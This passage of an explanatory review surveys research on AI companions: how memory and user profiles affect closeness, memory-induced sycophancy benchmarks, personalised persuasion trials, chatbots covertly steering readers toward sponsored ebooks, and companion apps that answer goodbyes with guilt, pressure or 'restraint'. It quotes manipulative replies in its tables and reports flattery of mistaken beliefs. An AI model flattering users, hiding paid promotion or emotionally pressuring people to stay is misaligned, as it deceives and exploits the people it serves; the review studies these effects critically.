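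Intent still matters for blame. A company that doesn't know its training rewards lies is careless at worst, but if it finds out and changes nothing, it has chosen to keep rewarding them. Developers can find out by training the same model with and without the suspect signal and comparing the replies. Williams and colleagues could attribute the harm to the feedback because their starting model had behaved well in almost every setting. OpenAI could test its April update this way by removing only the thumbs signal and checking how much flattery remains.

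## A trial that separated memory from personal profiles

Training on users' reactions changes a chatbot for everyone, while memory and personal profiles change it for one person. A company can fill in a profile before the first conversation. In September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial that tested memory and profiles separately. In the trial, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days.

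### Three versions of one chatbot

All participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events. They were then randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot. For the profile group, a language model turned the answers into a plain-English description of the person, which the chatbot received before every conversation. For the memory group, a language model summarised all the conversations so far at the end of each day, and the chatbot received this summary the next day. The control group's chatbot started every conversation afresh.

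Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as the foundations of a healthy relationship, boundaries with someone draining, or a difficult conversation the participant needed to have. The personalised chatbots had instructions to personalise subtly. For example, they could suggest the library as a quiet place to study without mentioning that the user liked quiet places. Both groups that used them still rated their chatbot as much more personalised than the control group rated theirs.

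Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time. Each day, they chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to it, and their ratings rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. The average rating over the five days was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the profile group. Participants also found the chatbot more competent and more useful over time, whichever version they used.

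The table compares each personalised version with the control. For the daily measures, the team calculated d after removing stable differences between people, which makes the values look larger than those from the PARO trial. "Exploratory" marks results that the team did not correct for the number of tests it ran.

| Outcome | Memory against control | Profile against control |
|---|---|---|
| Replies felt personalised (exploratory) | More (d = 0.67) | More (d = 0.79) |
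| Closeness, averaged over five days | No clear difference (d = 0.03) | No clear difference (d = 0.08) |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | No clear difference (d = 0.05) | No clear difference (d = 0.07) |
| Plausible suggestions accepted (exploratory) | More (d = 0.17) | No clear difference (d = 0.10) |
| Regret about sharing information | No clear difference (d = 0.08) | No clear difference (d = 0.13) |
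| Willingness to act on advice, first day (exploratory) | Less (d = −0.35) | Less (d = −0.41) |
| Approval of seeking advice from chatbots (exploratory) | Less (d = −0.23) | Less (d = −0.16) |

After the last conversation, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, believing they would earn money for each workable one and a bonus if all of them worked. They could open a box of 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, half of which the team considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The memory group took an average of about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group, and no more impossible ones.

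That is hardly evidence of harm, since taking a good suggestion makes sense. The test is also weak. Everyone saw the same suggestions, which were unrelated to anyone's history, so it measured whether trust built over five days of relationship advice carried over to suggestions about paperclips. And one of the "impossible" uses, replacing a compass needle, works if the paperclip is magnetised.

The trial's clearest hint that memory affects behaviour is that personal disclosure grew faster in the memory group. A language model counted the separate pieces of personal information in people's messages, and the count grew by 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group (d = 0.08 for the difference). This result is exploratory too, but the groups rated their conversations as equally deep and intimate, so people may tell a chatbot with memory more about themselves without realising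 it. The count could understate the effect, because people whose chatbot forgets everything have to repeat their background, and each repetition would count as a disclosure.

After the five days, participants in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. In the profile group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Relative to comfort with the chatbot, comfort with experts ended 0.30 points higher in the profile group than in the control group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.29). The equivalent difference for friends was 0.25 points and was not statistically significant.

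Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people don't use a chatbot working from a file of facts as a substitute for human advisers because it seems recognisably machine-like. They suggest that one that continues yesterday's conversation seems more human. But comfort fell with the control chatbot too, and it couldn't continue yesterday's conversation either. The trial also can't show that the chatbots caused the fall, because every participant used one, and several days of thinking about draining friends and old grievances might by itself put people off asking for help.

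### What the design could have hidden

On the first day, people were less willing to act on the memory chatbot's advice than on the control's, even though it had nothing yet to remember. This is probably because both personalised versions had extra instructions from the start, including one to avoid generic replies. In the paper's appendix, only the prompts for the personalised versions include a rule against escalating the user's emotions, although according to the main text all three versions received it. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may explain the first-day gap.

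This problem also affects the null results. If memory drew people closer to the chatbot while the extra instructions put them off, the two effects could have cancelled each other out. A cleaner control would have had the same instructions with an empty summary every day.

The trial rules out a large effect of memory on closeness over five days, because the margin of error on the difference was only about a quarter of a point. A slow effect is still possible, since closeness could have grown up to 0.09 points a day faster with memory. That difference is small over five days but would add up over several months if it continued.

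By the last day, the chatbot also had only a summary of four short conversations to draw on, all on topics the researchers had chosen. It was a plain assistant without a character, and its instructions forbade it from saying that it had a record of earlier sessions. By contrast, one companion user interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) had conversations of up to 1,000 turns, and another had been attached to the same character for six or seven years.

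### When a companion forgets

In users' own accounts, memory matters much more. Among the 3,930 Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one describes repeatedly reminding a character of things it went on forgetting. Another poster copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. After a model update changed a companion's personality, its user regarded the character as dead, and someone else compared an update to an unwanted breakup. (The team paraphrased the posts to protect the people who wrote them.)

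Namvarpour and colleagues explain such reactions with their three-part account. Fitting replies make a companion responsive in the present, memory and a consistent way of speaking give it a shared past with the user, and a stable name, a personality and emotional language make it a social other. Older companions had only some of these qualities. The hero of a novel can have a rich personality but can't answer a reader. The early chatbot ELIZA answered its users but kept no lasting history with them.

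The "shared past" in this account includes more than memory. One poster wanted a familiar character back, with its wording, emojis and excited punctuation. An update can change all of those while leaving every stored fact intact. Another poster had a panic attack when they found the site down, which is a loss of access rather than memory. Neither case shows that stored facts created the bond.

Even in this collection, more posts contributed to a theme about AI as an always available source of emotional support (about 1,550) than to themes about continuity. The theme that includes losing a familiar companion drew on 844 posts, and one about updates, subscriptions and technical failures drew on 584. These counts overlap and partly reflect the keywords the team searched for, but they fit the trial's finding that people can grow closer to a chatbot that keeps answering them, even if it remembers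 nothing.

### Stored memories and agreeable answers

Memory also changes the model's answers, sometimes for the worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a question it would get wrong if it relied on that belief. The model received the earlier conversation either in full or as short notes extracted by one of three commercial memory systems.

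The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. Each figure is the share of questions on which the model switched to the user's mistaken answer, out of those it had answered correctly without any history.

| How the model received the earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

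The main cause seems to be what the notes leave out. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that it is fine to keep a lost wallet, and the chatbot objects. The memory system may store only that he thinks finders can keep wallets, so a week later the model receives his opinion without the objection. Consistent with this, Mem0's results were almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or argued against it. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation cut the rate from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent and slightly improved the model's recall of facts.

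DeepMind's trial also used summaries that covered both sides, along with a list of facts about the user. Its chatbot may therefore have been less likely to agree with people than a product that stores only their opinions.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a second test, covers a wider range of faults. It defines over-personalisation as bringing up irrelevant personal details, giving near-identical answers to different questions, or siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. On its 1,700 test items, adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model with no information about a user can't bring the user's love of cooking into an answer about web security.

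The sycophancy scores are more informative because a model can agree with a false claim with or without memory. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant, and that models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question. Fixes that clearly reduced over-personalisation tended to make the models worse at using memories when they should.

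Both tests used artificial conversations and models that have since been replaced, so the exact rates will have changed. They also measured only the models' answers, but Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable advice makes people surer that they are right and less willing to apologise. If memory leads to more of that advice, it could do harm that a closeness scale would not detect.

The effect of personalisation also depends on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented user profiles and had another model compare their replies with and without the profile. A score of 50 per cent would mean the profile made no difference. When the model gave personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66 per cent of comparisons, but more accepting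 of the user's view of the problem in only 27 per cent. In debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70 per cent of comparisons.

A profile made the models kinder and more challenging as advisers, but more yielding as debating partners. The DeepMind chatbot was an adviser. A companion that acts as a friend may be closer to a debating partner. If so, the trial tested personal information in the safer of the two roles.

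### Why testimony and trials disagree

People who write about their companions can't compare them with an otherwise identical companion that forgets. Someone in the trial's memory group who felt closer to the chatbot by the fifth day might reasonably have credited its memory, but judging by the control group's scores, they would probably have felt just as close without it. Memory failures are also easy to notice and describe, while the effect of daily conversation builds up unnoticed.

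Another difference is that people in the trial gained a memory feature and never lost it, while many of the posts are about loss. Memory could do little to start a bond and still make it painful to break. This seems to me the best single explanation because it is consistent with both the trial and the posts, but no one has tested it directly.

Memory may also have little effect without the other features. The trial's chatbot had no personality that users could connect with a shared past, whereas many of the Reddit posters were talking to named characters. There are hints that memory helps create the impression of someone at the other end. In a month-long trial that Akbulut and colleagues summarise, memory made people see the AI more as a friend than a tool, without affecting their social or emotional health.

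Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, found a similar hint in conversations where language models played the users as well as the assistant. When the assistant had facts from supposed earlier sessions, the share of user messages that treated it as having a mind rose by 3.2 percentage points on average. Nearly all the increase came from two of the four models playing users. Those simulated users often asked how the assistant knew something, and without such questions the increase was 1.8 points. Real people who know that their app has a memory would be less surprised, so this remains a hypothesis to test on them.

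Finally, memory may matter a great deal to a few people. A search for posts about attachment and distress would find these people, but an effect on so few could easily go unnoticed in an average over 992 paid volunteers.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving volunteers a companion with a memory and a distinct character. After several months, researchers would erase the memory for one group, change the character's way of speaking for another, do both for a third and change nothing for the rest, then restore everything afterwards. If erasing the memory alone caused distress, the posters would be right about memory. If people were upset only when the character spoke differently, much of what the posters call forgetting would be a reaction to that change.

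### When to bring something up

Companion users care about when a memory comes up, not just how much the companion remembers. One person whom Guo and colleagues interviewed liked it when a companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet. But two days after a low mood, the same person was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" Another user was role-playing a life-or-death conflict when the character abandoned the scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. This user said, "He cannot tell which memories fit which moment."

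Guo and colleagues turned such complaints into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model has to check whether it is still true, whether the user permits this use, whether it would improve the reply, whether there is a reason to use it now, and how much can be concluded from it. For example, one bad night doesn't show that someone is an anxious person. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. Asking has a drawback, because a question about whether to discuss a painful subject reminds the user of it.

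Two language models compared five models' replies to 80 invented situations, with and without these instructions. The judges preferred the Reconsider replies by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. Much of that advantage may come from the general advice on conversation also in the instructions. When the team used two of the models to compare Reconsider with a version that had the general advice but no rules about memory, the margins shrank to 6 and 8 points. The two judges often disagreed, and no companion users judged the replies.

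Instructions of this kind also give the model every memory and rely on it to use them with restraint. Namvarpour and colleagues would move more of the control to separate software that selects which memories the model receives. Users could inspect, correct, delete or export the stored memories, and keep chosen ones when a company replaces the model. This would address several of the losses that the Reddit posters described, though not the loss of a familiar way of speaking. The team also warns that owning a companion's memories might strengthen the attachment, which could make leaving harder even though the feature is meant to make it easier.

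## Persuasion experiments with personal data

In DeepMind's trial, giving a chatbot a profile of the user barely changed how close people felt to it, but a profile could still make a chatbot more persuasive.

Researchers use the term "personalised persuasion" for three techniques. Suppose a charity wants a donation from a retired nurse who is shy and orderly. It can fit the argument to her profile by writing about a hospital instead of a school. It can match the style to her personality by sending a calm, tidy letter instead of an excited one. Or it can learn which tactics work on her. If she ignored two appeals with a deadline but gave money after one that quoted a doctor, the next appeal will quote a doctor.

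### Debating an opponent who has six facts about you

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personalized arguments in ten-minute online debates. The 900 participants, all in the United States, debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and each argued a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was instructed to use these facts "astutely". Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

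The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no facts. The last column gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
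| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human without it 64.4 per cent of the time. The odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, were therefore 1.812 to 1, or 81.2 per cent higher than even odds.

But the 81 per cent figure reflects two changes, because the comparison replaces a human with GPT-4 and also supplies personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, an increase in odds of 49 per cent. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give a corrected interval of −2.9 to +127.6 per cent (p = 0.07) and urge caution about crediting GPT-4's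 advantage to personalisation. With only 150 debates of each kind, the result is compatible with both no benefit and more than a doubling of the odds.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal facts. The style of its arguments was much the same with and without them, but the team suspects that it raised different issues when it had them. In every other condition, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue, so GPT-4 may have succeeded partly by preventing this shift. Participants took the last survey straight after the debate, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

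### Personal data against other ways to persuade

Detecting a small benefit from personal data takes a much larger experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

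The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, they added the person's initial score and their written reasons for it to the model's instructions. The other two also used nine other details, including age, political party and trust in AI. In one, the researchers trained models on persuasive conversations that contained this information. In the other, a reward model used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies.

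Averaged across all three methods, personal data moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The table compares this effect with those of other changes the team tested.

| Change to the system | Extra movement of opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personal data | +0.43 |
| Reward model trained to persuade, commercial models | +0.63 |
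| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | +2.29 |
| Reward model trained to persuade, open models | +2.32 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a written message | +2.94 |
| GPT-4o version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that personalisation matters less than training and prompting. Most of their table supports this, but on commercial models their reward model did barely better than personal data. The benefit of more computing power was also unclear among those models.

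The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims. When told to rely on information, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Instructing another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Still, someone who changes their mind because of false claims they have no time to check has been poorly informed, and a chatbot can persuade people this way without knowing their age or party.

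A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the whole effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the part due to personal data faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 points of it would remain.

### Why 81 per cent and 0.43 points can both be right

The results appear to conflict mostly because their comparison groups differ. The 81 per cent figure compares GPT-4 to a human, while the 0.43-point figure compares a model with personal data to one without it. In the debate experiment, the fair counterpart to the 0.43 points is the 49 per cent, whose margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

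The units also make the debate result look larger. If 50 per cent of people would have come to agree anyway, raising their odds by 49 per cent brings the share to about 60 per cent. If only 10 per cent would have, the share rises to about 14 per cent. These changes in share are different from an average movement on a 100-point scale, which may reflect small shifts by many people.

The amount of data can't explain the difference, because the larger experiment supplied more of it and found a smaller effect. What people revealed during the conversation might explain it. In the debates they argued an assigned side, which told GPT-4 little about their real views, so the six facts may have been useful. Hackenburg's participants gave their own views, and a model that answers their objections is already tailoring its case without a profile. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024)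 describes an example in which GPT-4 discussed people's own conspiracy beliefs with them. Belief fell by about 21 per cent, and the effect was still present two months later.

Length is another possible explanation. GPT-4 had three turns of one or two sentences in each debate, so choosing the right issue may have mattered more than it does in a longer conversation with room for dozens of facts. However, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* tested single messages, and its results don't fit this explanation. It found that GPT-4's messages persuaded people, but that targeting them on personal attributes didn't make them more persuasive, however many attributes the model used. One suggested reason is that the best case for a policy appeals to most people. Another is that GPT-4 represents the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately, in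 which case better models might do better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stress that their result doesn't show that personalisation can't work, and expect later experiments to find some advantage.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Matching the style to the person has produced more positive results, but mostly on a weaker measure. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", with similar pairs for other traits. 120 people then compared the advertisements.

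Extraverts preferred the advertisement written for them. Each additional standard deviation of extraversion increased preference for that advertisement by 0.40 standard deviations. Matching advertisements to openness and conscientiousness had somewhat smaller effects, and matching to agreeableness had none. In a repeat with 471 people, the effect for extraversion was 0.29. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities made no significant difference. When the advertisements were for trainers, only matching to openness and extraversion still affected preferences.

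People who prefer an advertisement may not buy the phone. In a later study, participants saw several advertisements one after another and said how much they would pay for the phone. People one standard deviation more extraverted offered about $33 more when the advertisement was aimed at extraverts. But when 320 people each saw only one version, matching it to their personality raised their ratings of the message and had no clear effect on what they would pay. Seeing several versions probably makes people notice differences they would miss when scrolling past one. The same caution applies to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, in which people rated political advertisements matched to their openness as more persuasive.

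More personal information did not always help. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile in pretests, it tended to address the traits one by one instead of combining them, so they used only each person's single most extreme trait.

### Learning which tactics work on one person

The idea of recording which tactics work on someone predates chatbots. Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, in *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, call such a record a persuasion profile. It can be based on a questionnaire or on the person's past responses. In *Adaptive persuasive systems*, 73 people received text messages for two weeks to discourage snacking. Those whose messages used tactics suited to their questionnaire answers cut down on snacking more than those who got random or deliberately unsuitable tactics.

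In *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, Kaptein and van Halteren (2012) built profiles from behaviour instead. Their 1,129 participants used a commercial activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload its data. Anyone who hadn't done so for three days got an email. Some emails added that experts recommend frequent uploads (authority), that thousands of others take part (consensus), or that the reader should not miss out (scarcity). An email counted as successful if the person connected the monitor within 24 hours of opening it.

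For each person and tactic, the software estimated the chance of success as

estimate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

where n is the number of times it has tried the tactic on that person, k is the number of successes, μ is the success rate expected beforehand, and M is how many tries that expectation counts for. Suppose authority is expected to work half the time and M is 4. After a man ignores four authority emails, the estimate for him falls from 50 per cent to (0 + 2) / (4 + 4), or 25 per cent. The software doesn't simply send the tactic with the best estimate. It draws a random value from the plausible range for each tactic and sends the one with the highest draw, so a tactic it has barely tried still gets a chance.

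Over periods of up to six months, 26.3 per cent of the adaptive emails succeeded, compared with 25.6 per cent of emails with randomly chosen tactics and 28.5 per cent of plain reminders. These differences were not significant. All the emails became less effective with repetition. The decline was slower for the adaptive emails than for the plain ones, but not significantly slower than for the random ones, so variety alone might explain the slower decline. The software also had little data to learn from, since each person received only about nine reminders spread over four kinds of message.

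A chatbot in daily use would collect far more evidence. Persuasion profiles also come closer to manipulation than tailored arguments do, because a tactic that works on someone can be used for almost any request. Telling a parent how a policy affects schools gives them a relevant reason, but software that has learned that a man gives in to deadlines can impose one on a gym membership or an insurance policy even if there is no reason to hurry. This would exploit a weakness, much as Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots did when they singled out susceptible users.

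### Simulated insurance customers

*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It gave an insurance sales agent a memory of how trusting and price-sensitive each customer seemed, how they had haggled, and which tactics had worked. The agent also had notes on why earlier replies had been effective. The 60 customers, who renewed their motor insurance over a decade, were fictional, and language models wrote most of their dialogue.

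Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customers and also scored the agent's replies for persuasive appeal, so a high score may partly reflect what that model rates as persuasive rather than what persuades people. With a small language model, MERIT scored 4.10 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the same model without a memory. With a larger model it scored 4.74, barely ahead of a rival memory system at 4.68. Oddly, removing any one part of MERIT cut the small model's score to below 2.6, well under its score with no memory, which is another reason to doubt the results. Human annotators also preferred MERIT's replies, but they judged only the text, and the experiment did not test whether real customers would renew a policy.

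Simulated people can also respond very differently depending on which model plays them. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a direct approach succeeded in 25.2 per cent of attempts with GPT-5-nano as the listener and 4.9 per cent with Qwen. Such tests can help developers compare systems, but they don't measure how easily a real customer would give in.

### Selling books to real people

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the strongest of the recent commercial experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a real ebook to receive, having secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used a search page, and the others talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really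 were, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
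| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect, while conversation alone had little. People who had been steered were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Once people learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot.

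The experiment did not vary personal data, but the models personalised their pitches by tying books to what readers had told them. They did this far more often for sponsored books than for others, and readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when this gap was larger. Adding caveats to rival books and describing them flatly predicted sponsored choices more strongly. The experiment did not assign these tactics, so these are only correlations. For example, a talkative reader might give a chatbot more to work with and also be easier to please.

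A reader who hears doubts only about the unsponsored books gets a distorted comparison, and most participants didn't notice. This fits the definition of manipulation better than a well-chosen recommendation does. But the stakes were low, and each participant took part in only one sitting of about 11 minutes.

Longer experiments with real people are rare. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta et al., 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who argued with a chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. Participants filled in personality questionnaires and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. The data could show whether a chatbot's influence grows or fades over a month, but the researchers didn't vary the personal information the chatbot received. Of the 2,644 people who registered, they kept only those who completed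 all four sessions, and those who left may have been the hardest to persuade or the most annoyed.

### From strangers to friends

The chatbots in these experiments argued about policy with strangers for a few minutes, using at most a person's demographics, personality scores and political opinions. The results may not apply to a companion app that gives advice as a friend would. Such an app may have information showing that its user can't bear to disappoint anyone, and she may have turned to it because she trusts it. A request that plays on that fear could sway her in a way that one based on her age and party would not.

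Familiarity could also make less difference than this suggests. Political chatbots seem to persuade by supplying facts that people lack, but a woman deciding whether to leave her husband knows far more about her marriage than the chatbot does. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people reported following advice on health, careers and relationships from a chatbot they had talked to for only 20 minutes, and an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

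Researchers could test whether personal knowledge makes a companion more persuasive by letting people confide in it for several months and then having it recommend one of two equally good charities. For half of the users, the companion would draw on what they had told it. For the rest, it would make the same recommendation in the same warm tone without using any of that information. Comparing the two groups' donations would show whether using the information made the companion more persuasive.

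## Companion apps that try to stop users leaving

A product can get its owner's attention without any information about the owner. The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet that the Japanese toymaker Bandai launched in 1996, was an egg-shaped key ring with three buttons and a small grey screen. The original version didn't record its owner's name. According to Disegno's *Preteen Dreams*, it gave high-pitched beeps when the creature needed food, play, medicine or cleaning up, and the creature would die if left alone for even half a day.

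Akihiro Yokoi, the inventor of the Tamagotchi, told The New York Times in 1997 that pets are mostly hard work, but that people come to love them by caring for them. Donath writes in *Artificial Pets* that people became extremely attached to the toy despite its simple animations. *How Tamagotchi Trained Millennials for the Era of Needy Devices* attributes the illusion of life to the toy's alerts, which came at unpredictable times. None of these accounts compares the toy with a silent version, so they can't show how much the beeps contributed.

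The Tamagotchi's main feature was initiative, since it beeped unprompted, but it also had limited forms of adaptivity and personhood. It adapted slowly, growing into a different adult depending on how well its owner had looked after it. It also made a modest claim of personhood by having needs. Its beeps signaled those needs, and unlike an alarm clock, the creature could die if its owner ignored them.

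Bandai sold about 40 million of the original Tamagotchi toys, but the craze faded by 1998 and left the company with a heavy loss on unsold stock. Most owners' attachment therefore probably didn't last. Owners could also refuse the toy's calls for attention. It sometimes called when it was neither hungry nor unhappy, and owners improved its discipline score by pressing "scold".

In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) uses the sociologist Sherry Turkle's work to connect the Tamagotchi to today's companion apps. In Turkle's view, people are wired to respond to things that seem to need care, even when they know that a machine understands nothing. A companion app can express apparent needs in words just as a user is leaving.

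### Saying goodbye to six apps

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied the moment when users leave a companion app, because many users announce it. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11 and 20 per cent of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. On some apps, more than half did so after longer conversations. De Freitas notes that a goodbye signals that the app is about to lose a user, which matters if the app makes money from engagement.

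Those figures come from real users. The team's audit of 1,200 farewells instead used staged conversations, in which the apps' replies were genuine but nobody was actually trying to leave. The researchers started 200 fresh conversations on each of six apps, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot in each one, and then sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list.

On five of the six apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies contained at least one tactic that the team classed as emotional manipulation. The share was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.ai and 13.5 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and wellness and produced no such replies. Including it would lower the average to 31 per cent. Both averages count each app equally, regardless of how many people use it.

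| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a reward for staying | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Implies that the user can't leave without permission | 13.4% |
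| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107 per cent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

Flourish's result shows that a chatbot can let users leave without trying to stop them. The team thinks an app built for well-being behaves differently from one built to retain users, which is plausible but hard to establish from one app. Chai doesn't fit this explanation well, because its developer has published experiments on selecting replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest share of the other five apps. However, the researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, which may not select replies the same way the app does.

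It is also unclear whether anyone at these companies designed the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and users write some of Character.ai's characters. A character that a user has described as a possessive vampire may block the door because of that description. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions or from training, and whether designers know how common they are.

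The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship. Because the audit tested only short conversations, it can't show how a companion would respond to a user after storing months of memories about them.

### What people did after the reply

The team refers to four experiments, but one of its four main studies was the audit. The other three tested 3,458 people in total.

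In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid them for any extra minutes but didn't tell them so in advance, so money can't explain why they stayed.

The control reply wished participants a calm and peaceful day, and the other five replies came from the audit. The table's last column comes from the third experiment, in which 1,137 people read one of these replies in a short exchange on a fictional app and rated whether they would consider giving up the app. The control reply in that experiment was a flatter "Okay. That's all for now."

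| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
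| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics made people stay longer and write more. The team's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement seems to refer to the number of messages people sent after the app hinted at one more thing. The same people stayed about six times as long as the control group and wrote seven times as many words. These multiples are large partly because hardly anyone in the control group wrote anything after saying goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about 82 seconds and three or four short messages.

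In the second experiment, 1,160 participants talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes, then received either a neutral goodbye or the hint. The hint worked equally well after both lengths of conversation. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune, since the tactics work on the general population after only five minutes. But ten extra minutes of conversation is very different from a long relationship, and the team tested only the tactic that seems least likely to depend on one.

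### Curiosity, anger and politeness

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how the reply made them feel. People who received the hint stayed largely out of curiosity. Anger was linked to more messages and more words for all five tactics, but not to more time, which suggests that angry people sent short, sharp retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement.

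The second experiment supports the finding about enjoyment. On a 100-point scale, the hint raised curiosity by 15 points after the longer conversation and 18 after the shorter one, but hardly changed how much people expected to enjoy continuing. Expecting more pleasure therefore wasn't why they stayed, though some may have enjoyed the extra conversation, which the questions didn't cover.

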